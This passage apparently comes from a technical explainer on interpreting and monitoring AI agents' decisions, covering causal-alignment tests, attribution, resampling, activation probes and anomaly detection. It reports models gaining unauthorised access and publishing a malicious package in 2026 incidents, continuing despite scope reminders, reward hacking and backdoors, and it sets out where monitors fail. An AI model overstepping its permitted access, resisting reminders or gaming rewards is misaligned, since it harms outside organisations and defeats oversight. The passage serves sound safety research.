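Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) report in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that Zhengxuan Wu and others replied to Makelov's objection by arguing that an explanation found by DAS is still useful if it predicts and controls the network's behaviour. That may be enough to steer a model, but an operator who wants to understand why the agent pays needs to know which pathways it uses when nobody intervenes.

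### Several explanations can fit the same network

Even without false features, more than one causal model may pass the test. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check almost every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms for this function, and both had alignments with perfect IIA, 159 in total.

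Starting from circuits also failed to identify a single interpretation. The researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that could each do the task alone, and these had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. In larger networks, with five neurons per hidden layer, the median number of perfect alignments was 3,700. Fewer than 2% of all the networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

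The problem shrank when a network learned several tasks at once, up to about four. Language models learn many more, so they may allow fewer rival explanations, but Méloux and colleagues say this would have to be demonstrated. They also found that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

Some of these differences would not matter to an operator. For example, a network can compute "exclusive or" as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and both versions use the same two inputs. If every explanation that fits the refund agent leaves out the customer's name, the operator doesn't need to know which one is right.

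But the operator cannot list every explanation that fits. Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test, and in the Alpaca study the researchers chose all four by hand. The operator can instead write down the rival explanations that would be harmful if true, such as "pay whenever the order number is well formed" or "escalate if the customer often asks for refunds", and then choose requests and swaps for which these rivals and the intended flow predict different decisions. If the results match only the intended flow, the operator has ruled out those rivals, though perhaps not others.

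### Training a network to follow the flow

Instead of searching a finished network for the causal model, developers can train the network to match it. In interchange intervention training, they decide in advance where each variable should be. For the refund agent, they might reserve 64 coordinates at layer 20 for V and another 64 for L. During training, a program swaps these coordinates between requests and penalises the network whenever its decision differs from the one in the table. Developers can add this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

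loss = loss on normal requests + λ × loss on swapped requests

The coefficient λ sets how much the swap loss counts. This loss is the same as in DAS, but here training changes the network's weights and keeps the swap locations fixed. Since there is no search for an alignment, the result cannot come from a flexible alignment map.

*CAuSE* (2025), a paper on explaining classifiers that combine several types of input, contrasts interchange intervention training with ordinary imitation, where a student model only has to reproduce a teacher's answers. It says this training guarantees that interventions on matched variables have similar effects. In practice, the guarantee can only be as good as the network's performance on swaps, including new ones.

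The method takes more computation than aligning a finished network. The rotation matrix in the Alpaca study had 16.8 million adjustable numbers, while Alpaca itself has about 400 times as many. Each swap also requires running the network on two inputs instead of one.

Specifying the correct output after each swap may be harder still. A program can look up the correct refund decision in the table. For the coding agent, someone would have to decide which edit should follow when the agent receives the diagnosis from a different repository, and there may be no sensible answer. Success with classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, is therefore limited evidence that the method would work for such an agent.

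Training on swaps of V and L also doesn't stop a threat from influencing the decision through other activations. To prevent that, developers would have to include the reverse swaps, in which everything except V and L comes from another request. Once IIA is part of the training objective, a high score is weaker evidence, because the network may have learned to handle swaps in a way that has little to do with how it handles normal requests. The operator would still have to test the network with new requests and with interventions not used in training.

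## Extending the analysis from one decision to a trajectory

The tests so far examine one decision at a time, such as whether the refund agent still pays after a researcher changes V in its activations. But an agent may make the choice that matters many steps before the action that reveals it, and every step in between changes the text the agent reads. To check a decision flow over a whole run, researchers need to know which earlier step led to an action and the last point at which the agent could still have acted differently.

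### Three assumptions that fail in agents

According to Aghzal and colleagues, successful work on circuits has relied on three assumptions that agents often violate.

The first is that a few components or tokens cause the behaviour. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", changing "keys" to "key" changes "are" to "is", so a researcher knows which word to study and can look for the attention heads that tell the verb whether it is singular or plural. An agent's next click may depend on the task, the page, the list of available actions and everything it has already tried, and it's often unclear which of these to vary.

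Patching also requires two inputs that differ in one respect, but an agent's context grows with each action and its environment changes, so step 6 of one run rarely has a counterpart in another. A failure may begin before the step where it appears. If an agent chooses the wrong website at step 3 and navigates it competently until step 9, researchers who analyze step 9 will be examining the wrong decision.

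Finally, these methods treat the model as a closed system. If a web agent computes exactly the same click on two days but fails on one because the site is down for maintenance, its activations won't explain the difference.

Aghzal and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of failure. A surface-level failure is an error in the text the agent produces, such as when one agent left out a closing bracket while specifying a link about attractions in Hong Kong. In a trajectory-level failure, the actions are well formed but the agent has made the wrong decision, as when the agent looking for Ronaldo's statistics on ESPN ended up on Wikipedia. They expect current tools to partly apply to surface-level failures and to fall short on trajectory-level ones, though they acknowledge that some failures fall in between. Most of the failures that an expected decision flow rules out are trajectory-level.

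### A web agent that invents page elements

To test these claims, Aghzal and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. Each task allowed at most ten steps. At each step, the model received a summary of the page and had to choose an action from a list of those available. The researchers counted an action as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list. In 300 episodes, the model produced 2,071 actions, of which 32.6% were hallucinated.

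In one task, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. It tried to type into a search box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the page had no such box. It could have clicked the "Shop" link instead. The invented elements were often search boxes or buttons, which suggests that the model had chosen a strategy without checking whether the page supported it.

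The researchers looked for this strategy with the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word scores as if that layer were the last. In the last seven of the model's 28 layers, hallucinated actions converged on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", while valid actions converged on text from the page.

To find which components are responsible for hallucinated actions, the researchers multiplied each MLP layer's output by ten, one layer at a time, and separately added noise to individual attention heads. These changes sometimes turned valid actions into invalid ones, but the results were often gibberish, such as "VAR" followed by a long string of zeros, rather than a plausible button that was missing. The researchers then tried more than 40 combinations of strengthened attention heads and rescaled MLPs. The best combination fixed 8.9% of the hallucinated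 actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. They conclude that no small group of components is responsible.

When the model invented a "Search" element, adding noise to the list of actions lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 when the noise was added to the task description. Restoring the original activations recovered up to 0.36, so the list clearly matters. But the strongest recovery came from the last layer, where the activations have nearly become the output, so it doesn't show where the decision arose. It also doesn't show which property of the list makes the model invent an element.

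Linear probes trained on activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted whether the coming action would be hallucinated with an AUROC of 0.80. Aghzal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model commits to the wrong plan before it writes the wrong token. The probes could also be detecting pages on which the model tends to fail, such as those without a search box, whether or not it has already chosen an action.

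The probes' directions were tested by steering the model with them at different points in its output. The selector is the part of an action that identifies the page element.

| Intervention | Hallucinated actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of rescaled components | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steering at the start of the selector | 85.4% | 7.0% |
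| Same steering, with the list in a new format | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The 85% is much better than the component results, but it comes from a later point than the AUROC of 0.80. The prompt asks the model to write a one-sentence thought and the type of action before the selector. A thought such as "I will search for the car" would reveal most of the plan, so a probe at that later point may be detecting what the model has already written. At the end of the prompt, steering fixed fewer than half of the cases.

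For the new format, the researchers changed the list from JSON, a structured data format, to numbered items. The probes became much less accurate, and steering with the original vector fixed 27 percentage points fewer cases. The direction therefore depends partly on how the designer wrote the prompt. The reported percentages fit 35 fixes in 41 cases for the old format and 18 in 31 for the new one, and with so few cases the size of the drop is uncertain. An action counts as fixed if it is on the list, so clicking an irrelevant link would count.

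The researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but reproduces its own input. The ten features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. The autoencoder had learned its features from ordinary text, which contains few examples of an agent tracking a goal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) announces early work on sparse autoencoders averaged over a turn, which might suit agents better.

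To make a matched pair of runs, the researchers took a step where the model had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the list of actions and ran the model again. The model hallucinated in only 38% of cases. At the next step, it chose the same action in both runs 28% of the time, and the pages it had reached in the two runs shared about half their words.

Aghzal and colleagues treat both results as obstacles to patching. The second is serious, but the first is less so. The 38% of pairs that produced a hallucination differ in one entry of one list, which is close to what patching requires. A researcher could study the decision at that step by replacing the entry with one of the same length. But the pairs can't support a comparison of activations several steps later.

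### Attributing an action to earlier steps

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) proposes a way to find the part of an agent's history that led to an action, even when the run contains no error. In the paper's example, a customer asks about a delayed shipment, and the agent immediately issues a refund. The customer may be pleased, and the log shows no failure, but the agent issued the refund because of a stored memory that earlier refunds received high ratings.

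Their method divides the run into components C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which is one message, memory, tool result or thought. It then reveals them to the model one at a time and measures how likely the final action a has become:

ψ_i = log p(a | C₁, …, C_i)
g_i = ψ_i − ψ_{i−1}

The gain g_i is the change when component i appears. With invented numbers, the refund might look like this:

| Component revealed | ψ | Gain | Probability of the refund |
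|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks where the shipment is | −9.0 | | 0.01% |
| Tool reports a delay | −7.5 | 1.5 | 0.06% |
| Memory of high ratings for refunds | −2.5 | 5.0 | 8% |
| Thought: "A refund will satisfy the customer" | −0.3 | 2.2 | 74% |

The memory has the largest gain. If the expected flow says that past ratings may not influence a refund, this is a candidate violation.

Next, the method scores each sentence s within the most influential components. It adds two quantities:

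drop = log p(a | history) − log p(a | history without s)
hold = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | history)

The drop is large if removing the sentence makes the action unlikely. The hold is high if the sentence makes the action likely without any other context.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, seven of which they designed. In one, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. In another, an agent had to write a training manual from a report it could not find. The agent claimed to have used alternative sources, but the method attributed the manual to the user's request, which had described the report's findings.

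Five people marked the sentences they thought were most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for a method that only measures the effect of removing each sentence. This shows that the method agrees with human readers, but they might also be wrong about what influenced the model. A more convincing test would be to plant a memory with a known effect on the agent and see whether the method finds it.

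The gains also depend on the order of the components. If two memories contain the same information, the first gets the credit and the second gets almost none. If a memory matters only in combination with a later tool result, the tool result gets the credit. The agent's last thought often scores highly just because it states the action.

The method uses only text and output probabilities, although the paper describes its results as internal drivers. In a mechanistic study, it is mainly useful for narrowing the search. Once the operator suspects the memory of high ratings, they can patch activations between runs on the original history and runs on a copy where a harmless memory replaces that one.

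### Locating the commitment point

The commitment point is the layer, token or step after which the agent's choice is effectively settled. The values of ψ give a quick estimate of where it is. In the refund example, the choice was still unlikely after the memory appeared and became likely once the thought appeared. But ψ measures the probability of one exact piece of text, so it would miss a refund request worded slightly differently.

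Resampling avoids this by looking at outcomes. Suppose the refund agent has paid a claim without verifying it. The operator cuts the transcript at several points, including between sentences of the agent's reasoning, lets the model continue 50 times from each cut, and counts how often it ends up paying. The results might be:

| Transcript cut after | Continuations that end in payment |
|---|---|
| The customer's message | 10% |
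| "The customer sounds upset." | 14% |
| "The receipt looks genuine." | 84% |
| The lookup returns an error | 88% |
| "I will pay the refund." | 98% |

Here, the agent mostly decides when it judges the receipt, before the lookup, although the flow requires the lookup to come first. With 50 samples, each figure has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so the large jump is reliable, but the small rise after the lookup is not.

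The jump doesn't show that the sentence about the receipt caused the payment. The model may have decided while reading the customer's photograph, and the sentence may only reflect that decision. To test this, the operator replaces the sentence with one that has a different meaning, such as "The receipt is hard to read", and resamples from there. If the payment rate falls, the sentence affects the decision. If it stays near 84%, the decision probably depends on something earlier, which the operator can look for in the activations.

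A choice can be settled in normal circumstances and still be open to new evidence. An agent that would pay in 98% of continuations might stop at once if a message said the order was fraudulent. The operator should therefore also insert contrary evidence at each point and find out when it stops changing the agent's choice.

Following an agent past a single action requires an environment that can respond to that action. If the operator has saved the shop's database and the conversation at each step, they can restore both, change the result of one lookup, and let the agent continue. This replay gives a clean comparison for the next decision and deals with the closed-system assumption, because the environment is the same in both versions apart from the change.

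After that, the two runs will diverge, as they did for the web agent. One option is to compare only their outcomes over many replays. Another is to match the runs by event instead of step number, for example by comparing activations just before the payment in each run, even if it happens at step 7 in one and step 12 in the other. The surrounding text will still differ, so such comparisons need many runs. Aghzal and colleagues' agent used live websites, whose state a researcher generally can't save and restore.

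### Reconstructing decisions after Anthropic's incidents

In 2026, Anthropic applied several of these methods to real incidents. During cybersecurity exercises, four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic wanted to know whether the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise.

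In July, it had concluded that the models apparently had, because their written reasoning kept calling the internet a simulation. In its later assessment, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. It examined three of the incidents in depth, using the models' reasoning, questions inserted into the transcripts, resampling after edits, and readings of activations.

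In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each tool result from that run, without the surrounding transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly said that the systems were real for about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise the signs of a real system but rarely did so during the run.

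Anthropic also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, around action 70, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250, the figure had fallen to about 15%. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question promised a private reply, in 27% of cases compared with 13% otherwise.

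**Finding what would have changed the decision.** Anthropic then edited the evidence in the transcripts and resampled what the models did next:

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | More stated doubt, no clear change in behaviour |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0% |
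| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Stopped in 100% of continuations, compared with 5.5% without the edit |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the business was real | Acted against the target in 67%, compared with 69% without the edit |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Acted against the target in 23%, mostly by only reading data |

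These results distinguish two branch conditions in a decision flow, whether the target is real and whether the agent has permission. Permission affected what Opus 4.7 did, but more evidence that the target was real made no difference because the model already described it as real.

Mythos 5's reasoning included the condition "the system may be real", but this condition did not control its action. When it was about to commit to the upload, the added signs raised the share of continuations that mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%. With or without the signs, it took actions outside its permitted environment in about 45% of continuations.

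That 45% also matters for locating the commitment point, because the model's choice was less settled at around action 67 than the transcript suggests. The model appears to choose its plan there, more than a thousand actions before it published the package. In about half of the continuations from that point, however, it didn't act outside its environment during the next five turns, so the original run shows only one path the model could have taken.

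Anthropic found signs of what it calls a momentum effect, in which Mythos 5 became harder to stop as it went on. A reminder to stay within the task's scope made the model stop in 90% of continuations when the reminder came last in the transcript, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. However, these transcripts were edited so that the three turns showed the model carrying on despite the reminder. The effect could therefore come from this apparent precedent as well as from the reminder being further back.

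Natural language autoencoders, which are models that describe activations in words, gave weaker evidence. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, but at 44 of them (19%) the descriptions indicated that it was real. For example, one description mentioned a real payment page while the model wrote about a simulated one. This could reflect an unstated doubt, or the description could be of text that looked like a real payment page.

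A second tool measured how closely activations resembled those that usually precede a given word. Words that express uncertainty, such as "perhaps", scored highly at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves and only weak evidence of a gap between what the model wrote and what it represented.

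Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. For checking a decision flow, resampling from edited transcripts seems more useful, because it showed which evidence changed the models' actions, whereas the written reasoning had led to the mistaken conclusion in July. But the edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it. In the longer continuations, another Claude model invented the tool results, and language models graded most of the outputs overall. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the same incidents.

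### From single steps to whole runs

Suppose an operator finds that each step of an agent matches the expected flow with a probability of 0.95. If the steps are independent, the probability that a run of 20 steps matches throughout is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So almost two-thirds of runs would contain at least one deviation, even though 19 out of 20 steps are correct.

Deviations at different steps may be positively or negatively correlated, rather than independent. They often cluster, because an agent that misunderstands the task at the start will keep acting on its mistake. In the extreme case, 5% of runs deviate at every step and the other 95% never do. Each step still matches with probability 0.95, but now 95% of runs match throughout.

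The opposite happens if deviations are spread out. Suppose a coding agent must make one invalid call in every run before it learns a tool's format, at a point that varies from run to run. If each run has 20 steps, the match rate per step is again 0.95, but no run matches at every step. A rate of 0.95 per step is therefore consistent with anywhere from 0% to 95% of runs being free of deviations.

The exact probability that a run matches at every step is the product of each step's probability of matching given that all earlier steps matched. If this conditional probability is 0.98 at every step, because many of the deviations happen in runs that have already deviated, then about 67% of 20-step runs (0.98²⁰) match throughout. The operator needs complete runs to estimate these probabilities, since a random sample of steps doesn't show which deviations occurred in the same run.

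Anthropic's assessment raises the same question. Its internal research model eventually stopped attacking when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic resampled from that point, the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of continuations. If every later stretch of ten turns offered an independent 5.5% chance, the model would stop within 200 turns about 68% of the time. If a continuation that fails to stop at first never stops, the chance remains 5.5%. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

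### Do agents need new interpretability methods?

Aghzal and colleagues answer three objections to their call for new methods. One is that researchers only need to use existing tools more carefully. They reply that these tools give partial insights, such as that the list of actions matters, but not an explanation someone could use to fix the agent.

Their results make this objection more plausible than they concede. Steering, an existing tool, fixed most of the hallucinated actions in the original format. The component experiments were crude by comparison, because tripling a head's output changes everything it carries. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested one model on one kind of task, with a subset of the available methods. They treat invented page elements as a trajectory-level failure, but their probes, patches and steering all concern a single action. The case shows that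 one decision in a realistic agent is hard to explain. It offers less evidence about causes that develop over many steps, where the main obstacle is that paired runs diverge quickly.

A second objection is that testing behaviour is enough. The reply is that such tests show when an agent fails but not why, and may miss rare failures. The objection seems right for invented page elements, since a simple program could check each action against the list of page elements and reject any that doesn't match. Anthropic's incidents support the reply, because its tests before release missed the problem. None of them had combined mixed signs of a real environment with an exercise that had no permitted solution. Even so, the most informative experiments afterwards were behavioural tests on edited transcripts. Activation readings would add most when the text doesn't show what decided the agent's action,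 but they have not yet been reliable enough to settle such a case.

The third objection is that better training will remove the failures. Aghzal and colleagues reply that training without understanding the mechanism can cause new problems, and cite work in which training a model on insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated situations. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Training therefore seems to have helped considerably, but Anthropic had not been tracking the biased reasoning behind such actions. It found that additional alignment training reduced this reasoning but could not identify a root cause, so it is hard to predict whether the improvement will hold in situations unlike those tested.

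## Checking the decision flow while the agent runs

Suppose swaps have shown that the refund agent's decision depends on particular activations that represent V, whether the order is verified. A program called an activation monitor can then read V each time the agent is about to act and compare the action with the expected decision flow. Unlike most of the experiments so far, it can catch a deviation before the shop pays the refund. But because the monitor runs on every decision and nearly all decisions are fine, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

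### From a tested link to a live check

For the refund agent, a monitor could work like this:

1. The model writes a tool call. Before carrying it out, the program saves the activations at the layer and token where the swaps worked.
2. Probes turn these activations into estimates, such as a 4% probability that V is true and a 2% probability that L (over the limit) is true.
3. The program finds the decision that the table prescribes for those values, here "refuse", and compares it with the proposed call.
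4. If the two differ, the program logs the mismatch, holds the call for a person to review, or stops the agent.

The shop's records also contain V. When the agent proposes to pay a claim within the limit, there are therefore four cases:

| V in the records | V in the activations | What may have happened | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | The agent followed the flow | Log |
| false | false | The agent is paying an unverified claim for some other reason | Stop |
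| false | true | The agent misread the lookup | Stop |
| true | false | The policy allows the payment, but the agent has another reason for it | Review |

A rule on the agent's actions would stop both payments for unverified orders without reading any activations. The probe adds most in the last case, where the payment complies with the policy. But the probe may be wrong, so reviewing the payment makes more sense than stopping it. If the agent has to judge V from a photograph, the records don't help, and the probe shows at best what the agent concluded, not whether the conclusion was right.

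Forbidden influences are harder to monitor. The agent reads the whole message, so its activations will probably represent a threat whenever the customer makes one. A probe for threats would therefore raise an alarm even when the threat made no difference to the decision. To test for influence, the program could rerun the step with the threat's direction removed from the activations and see whether the score for "pay" falls. This takes another pass through the network, and backup components could hide the effect.

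The right response depends on what a mistake costs. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, h the harm from a missed deviation and c the cost of a review, a review is worthwhile when

p × h > c

If 80 euros are at stake and a review costs 4 euros, a review is worthwhile only when p exceeds 5%. Stopping the agent also frustrates the shop's customer, so it should require stronger evidence or a more harmful action. The operator should estimate p from runs like those in deployment and re-estimate it whenever the model or the prompt changes, since probes can lose accuracy even when only the format changes.

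### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions, and 10 of them deviate from the flow. The monitor detects 90% of deviations and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other decisions:

true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9
false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only about 8% of the alarms are real, although the monitor is right about 99% of decisions.

Reviewing alarms can be worthwhile even when only 8% of them flag real deviations. At 4 euros each, reviewing all 109 alarms costs 436 euros and prevents 720 euros in losses if each of the 9 deviations would have cost 80 euros. Stopping the agent at every alarm would block the 9 bad decisions but also interrupt 100 proper ones.

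Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make nearly half of the alarms real, but a stricter threshold usually misses more deviations too. A useful evaluation therefore reports the detection rate at a false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate. AUROC doesn't show this because it averages over all thresholds, including many nobody would use.

False alarms also accumulate over a run. If each step of a faultless 50-step run has an independent 1% chance of one, the chance of at least one is

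1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

As with deviations, the true figure depends on how the alarms are spread across runs, and it could be anywhere from 1% to 50%.

To keep false alarms at 1% per run, assuming independent steps, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per step. Confirming that rate takes about 15,000 independent faultless steps with no alarms. Most experiments in this field are much smaller.

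Adding a slower second check reduces false alarms. Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests running probes first, since they take little compute, and investigating only what they flag. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones. About 8 true alarms and 5 false ones remain, and the slower check has run 109 times instead of 10,000. The gain is smaller if both checks make the same mistakes, such as flagging a customer's joke as a threat.

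### Does the next step need a tool?

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built two monitors for tool-using agents. One checks a branch condition in the decision flow, such as whether a lookup is needed, by predicting whether the next step requires a tool. The other checks the kind of action that may follow by predicting whether the next tool call carries low, medium or high risk.

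The Barclays researchers trained the probes on recorded multi-step runs from a dataset published by NVIDIA. They used the correct next action in the dataset to label whether a tool was needed. For risk, they sorted tools by keyword, rating reading data as low risk, creating files as medium, and logging in, sending messages or running commands as high.

They averaged the activations of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B over the last 32 tokens before each action, and passed the averages through sparse autoencoders. A linear probe then made its prediction from selected features. For comparison, they also trained probes directly on the averaged activations:

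| Accuracy on held-out runs | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool need, from features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool need, from raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Tool risk, from features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Tool risk, from raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |

The risk probe's accuracy overstates how well it works because most calls are low risk. On the rows used for the feature-based probes, always answering "low" would be right 88.8% of the time for GPT-OSS and 86.7% for Gemma. The GPT-OSS probe on raw activations is still promising, since it found 64 of 83 high-risk calls and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 881.

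But the labels come from keywords, so a program could check the agent's written tool call for the same keywords before the agent executes it. For this definition of risk, the probe's main advantage is a slightly earlier warning. A probe would be more useful if risk depended on something that isn't in the call, such as why the agent wants to send a message.

The tool-need probe is easier to justify because no keyword list can determine whether a step needs a lookup. For GPT-OSS, the feature-based version detected 74% of the steps that needed a tool and raised false alarms on 23% of the rest. The version trained on raw activations detected 82%, with false alarms on 18% of the rest. Both false-alarm rates are far above the 1% in the refund example.

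The feature-based probe was more useful when the researchers compared it with what GPT-OSS did in 760 test episodes. The model failed to call a tool at 343 steps, about a third of those that needed one. The probe flagged roughly 258 of these failures.

The reported rates imply that the model correctly made no call at about 865 steps. If the probe's 23% false-alarm rate applies at those steps, the probe would produce about 200 false alarms, and slightly more than half of its alarms would be real. That proportion depends on the agent skipping a third of its necessary calls. If the agent skipped only 1% of them, there would be about 8 true alarms and still about 200 false ones.

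Tatsat and Shater then applied the probes, without retraining, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with different tools and prompts. The tool-need probe matched the correct labels at 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. They take this as evidence that the signal transfers, but say the thresholds need recalibrating.

The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. Judging by the paper's other figures, about 88% of these benchmark steps required a tool, so a monitor that always answered "tool needed" would match the GPT-OSS probe and beat the Gemma one. The feature-based risk probe agreed with the labels less than half the time on both models. In one stock-trading episode, it rated all five steps as high risk, including two that only looked up an order and an account.

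Tatsat and Shater prefer sparse features despite their lower accuracy on the original data, because a reviewer can see which features triggered an alarm. For GPT-OSS, the labels of the five leading tool-need features include "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". These labels would do little to help a reviewer understand an alarm, and they suggest that the probe relies partly on the request's topic.

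However, it doesn't rely only on the topic. In one long run about company finances, it gave a probability of 0.88 when the user asked for Tesla's income statement and 0.20 at the next step of the same request.

The researchers also removed the leading features and checked whether the probe's answer changed. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features reversed 4 of 10 answers. This tests only how the probe works, because the agent's own computation stayed the same. Tatsat and Shater leave the causal test of the agent's decision to future work. They also propose that the program use the probes to decide whether to allow, review or block a call, but their results cover only the warnings, not whether intervening improves an agent's performance.

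### Monitors for reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without doing the task as intended, as when a coding agent pastes the expected outputs into a function. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes activation probes that detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The company measured reward hacking in three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found it in 50% to 96% of runs. Its examples range from copying a remembered solution, against instructions, to recognising that the task is an evaluation. The coding agent's decision flow would rule out the copying, but not recognising an evaluation, as long as the edit still depends on the diagnosis.

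Goodfire found a direction by comparing average activations over simple, artificial code examples. It then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that most strongly activated this direction. One was about processors designed to do well on speed tests, and another was about a neural network that hid information in images to cheat at a task. The direction therefore seems to represent gaming a measure in general, not just a pattern in the artificial code.

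The same passages show a possible source of false alarms, because they describe cheating but nobody is actually doing it. An agent that reviews other people's code for rigged tests would presumably also represent the idea of cheating while doing its job properly. Evaluations of the monitor should include such agents.

According to Goodfire, its probes catch hacks that language models monitoring the chain of thought miss, and the probes generalize well beyond their training data. Goodfire proposes running the probes throughout a model's training, to pause a run during a hack or to find broken tasks that encourage hacking. These are a vendor's claims about its own method, so independent tests would carry more weight.

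A monitor's usefulness also depends on how often agents hack. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of hacks and raises a false alarm on 20% of honest runs. If half of all runs contain a hack, which is the low end of Goodfire's range, 82% of its alarms are real. If only one run in a thousand contains a hack, fewer than 0.5% of its alarms are real. The monitor could therefore be very useful on these benchmarks, or in training, but unusable for a deployed agent that rarely cheats.

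For the coding agent's flow, such a monitor checks for one kind of forbidden influence, that of the tests or the grader on the edit. An alarm would prompt the operator to inspect the run, but it wouldn't identify which file influenced the edit or show whether the agent had diagnosed the fault first.

### Detecting any departure from normal

A monitor for skipped lookups or reward hacking can only find the deviation its designers had in mind. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead learns what a network's internal behaviour looks like in trusted runs, and flags runs that differ. It needs no examples of the deviation. A simple version fits a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ to trusted activations, and scores a new activation h by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

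d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Suppose activations vary independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A shift of 1 unit is half a standard deviation in the first direction and ten standard deviations in the second.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this detector and many others on models with a known quirk. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, judging sentiment and comparing city populations.

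The researchers fitted the detectors to easy questions with four Alice-like names, then tested whether they could identify the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names. The best average AUROC was 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, from detectors that could also use the unlabelled test data. Detectors that used only trusted data, as a monitor must when a deviation first occurs, did modestly worse. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, every average was below 0.8 and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

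An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, and detection was usually easier. The detectors could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name, whether or not the network was using a different rule. An agent's runs contain many such clues. If most threats came from customers who wrote in French, an anomaly detector might flag the use of French instead of the threat's influence.

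The detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so combining several of them may help less than one would hope.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a different test. It measures how far a set of trusted examples can explain the model's output, and treats the output as anomalous if they explain it poorly. Keenan and colleagues avoid relying on distances between activations because they consider such distances vulnerable to obfuscation. These distances also did not reliably reveal Liu and Chen's hidden pathways, which is another reason to be cautious about using them.

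The evaluation mainly covered backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a trigger. On image models, the method scored an average of 0.93 out of 1 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The paper also reports a significant improvement for several kinds of backdoor in language models, including models trained to obscure the backdoor. These results are encouraging, but a backdoor usually switches a model between two distinct behaviours, so a subtler threat, such as one that makes a refund agent slightly more generous, could be much harder to detect.

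Anomaly detection for a decision flow depends heavily on the choice of trusted runs. Any bad habits in those runs will count as normal, as they would in a flow learned from past behaviour. If the shop starts selling a new product, proper refunds for it may look abnormal. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify which variable or rule was involved. These limits make anomaly detection better suited to choosing runs for review than to stopping an agent.

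### What each kind of check can catch

| Check on | Can catch | Can miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Forbidden calls, wrong order, wrong amounts | Permitted actions taken for forbidden reasons | Writing the rules; evaluating one can take milliseconds |
| Chain of thought | Stated reasons and plans, including some that nobody listed | Reasons that the model doesn't write down | Running a second model on long transcripts |
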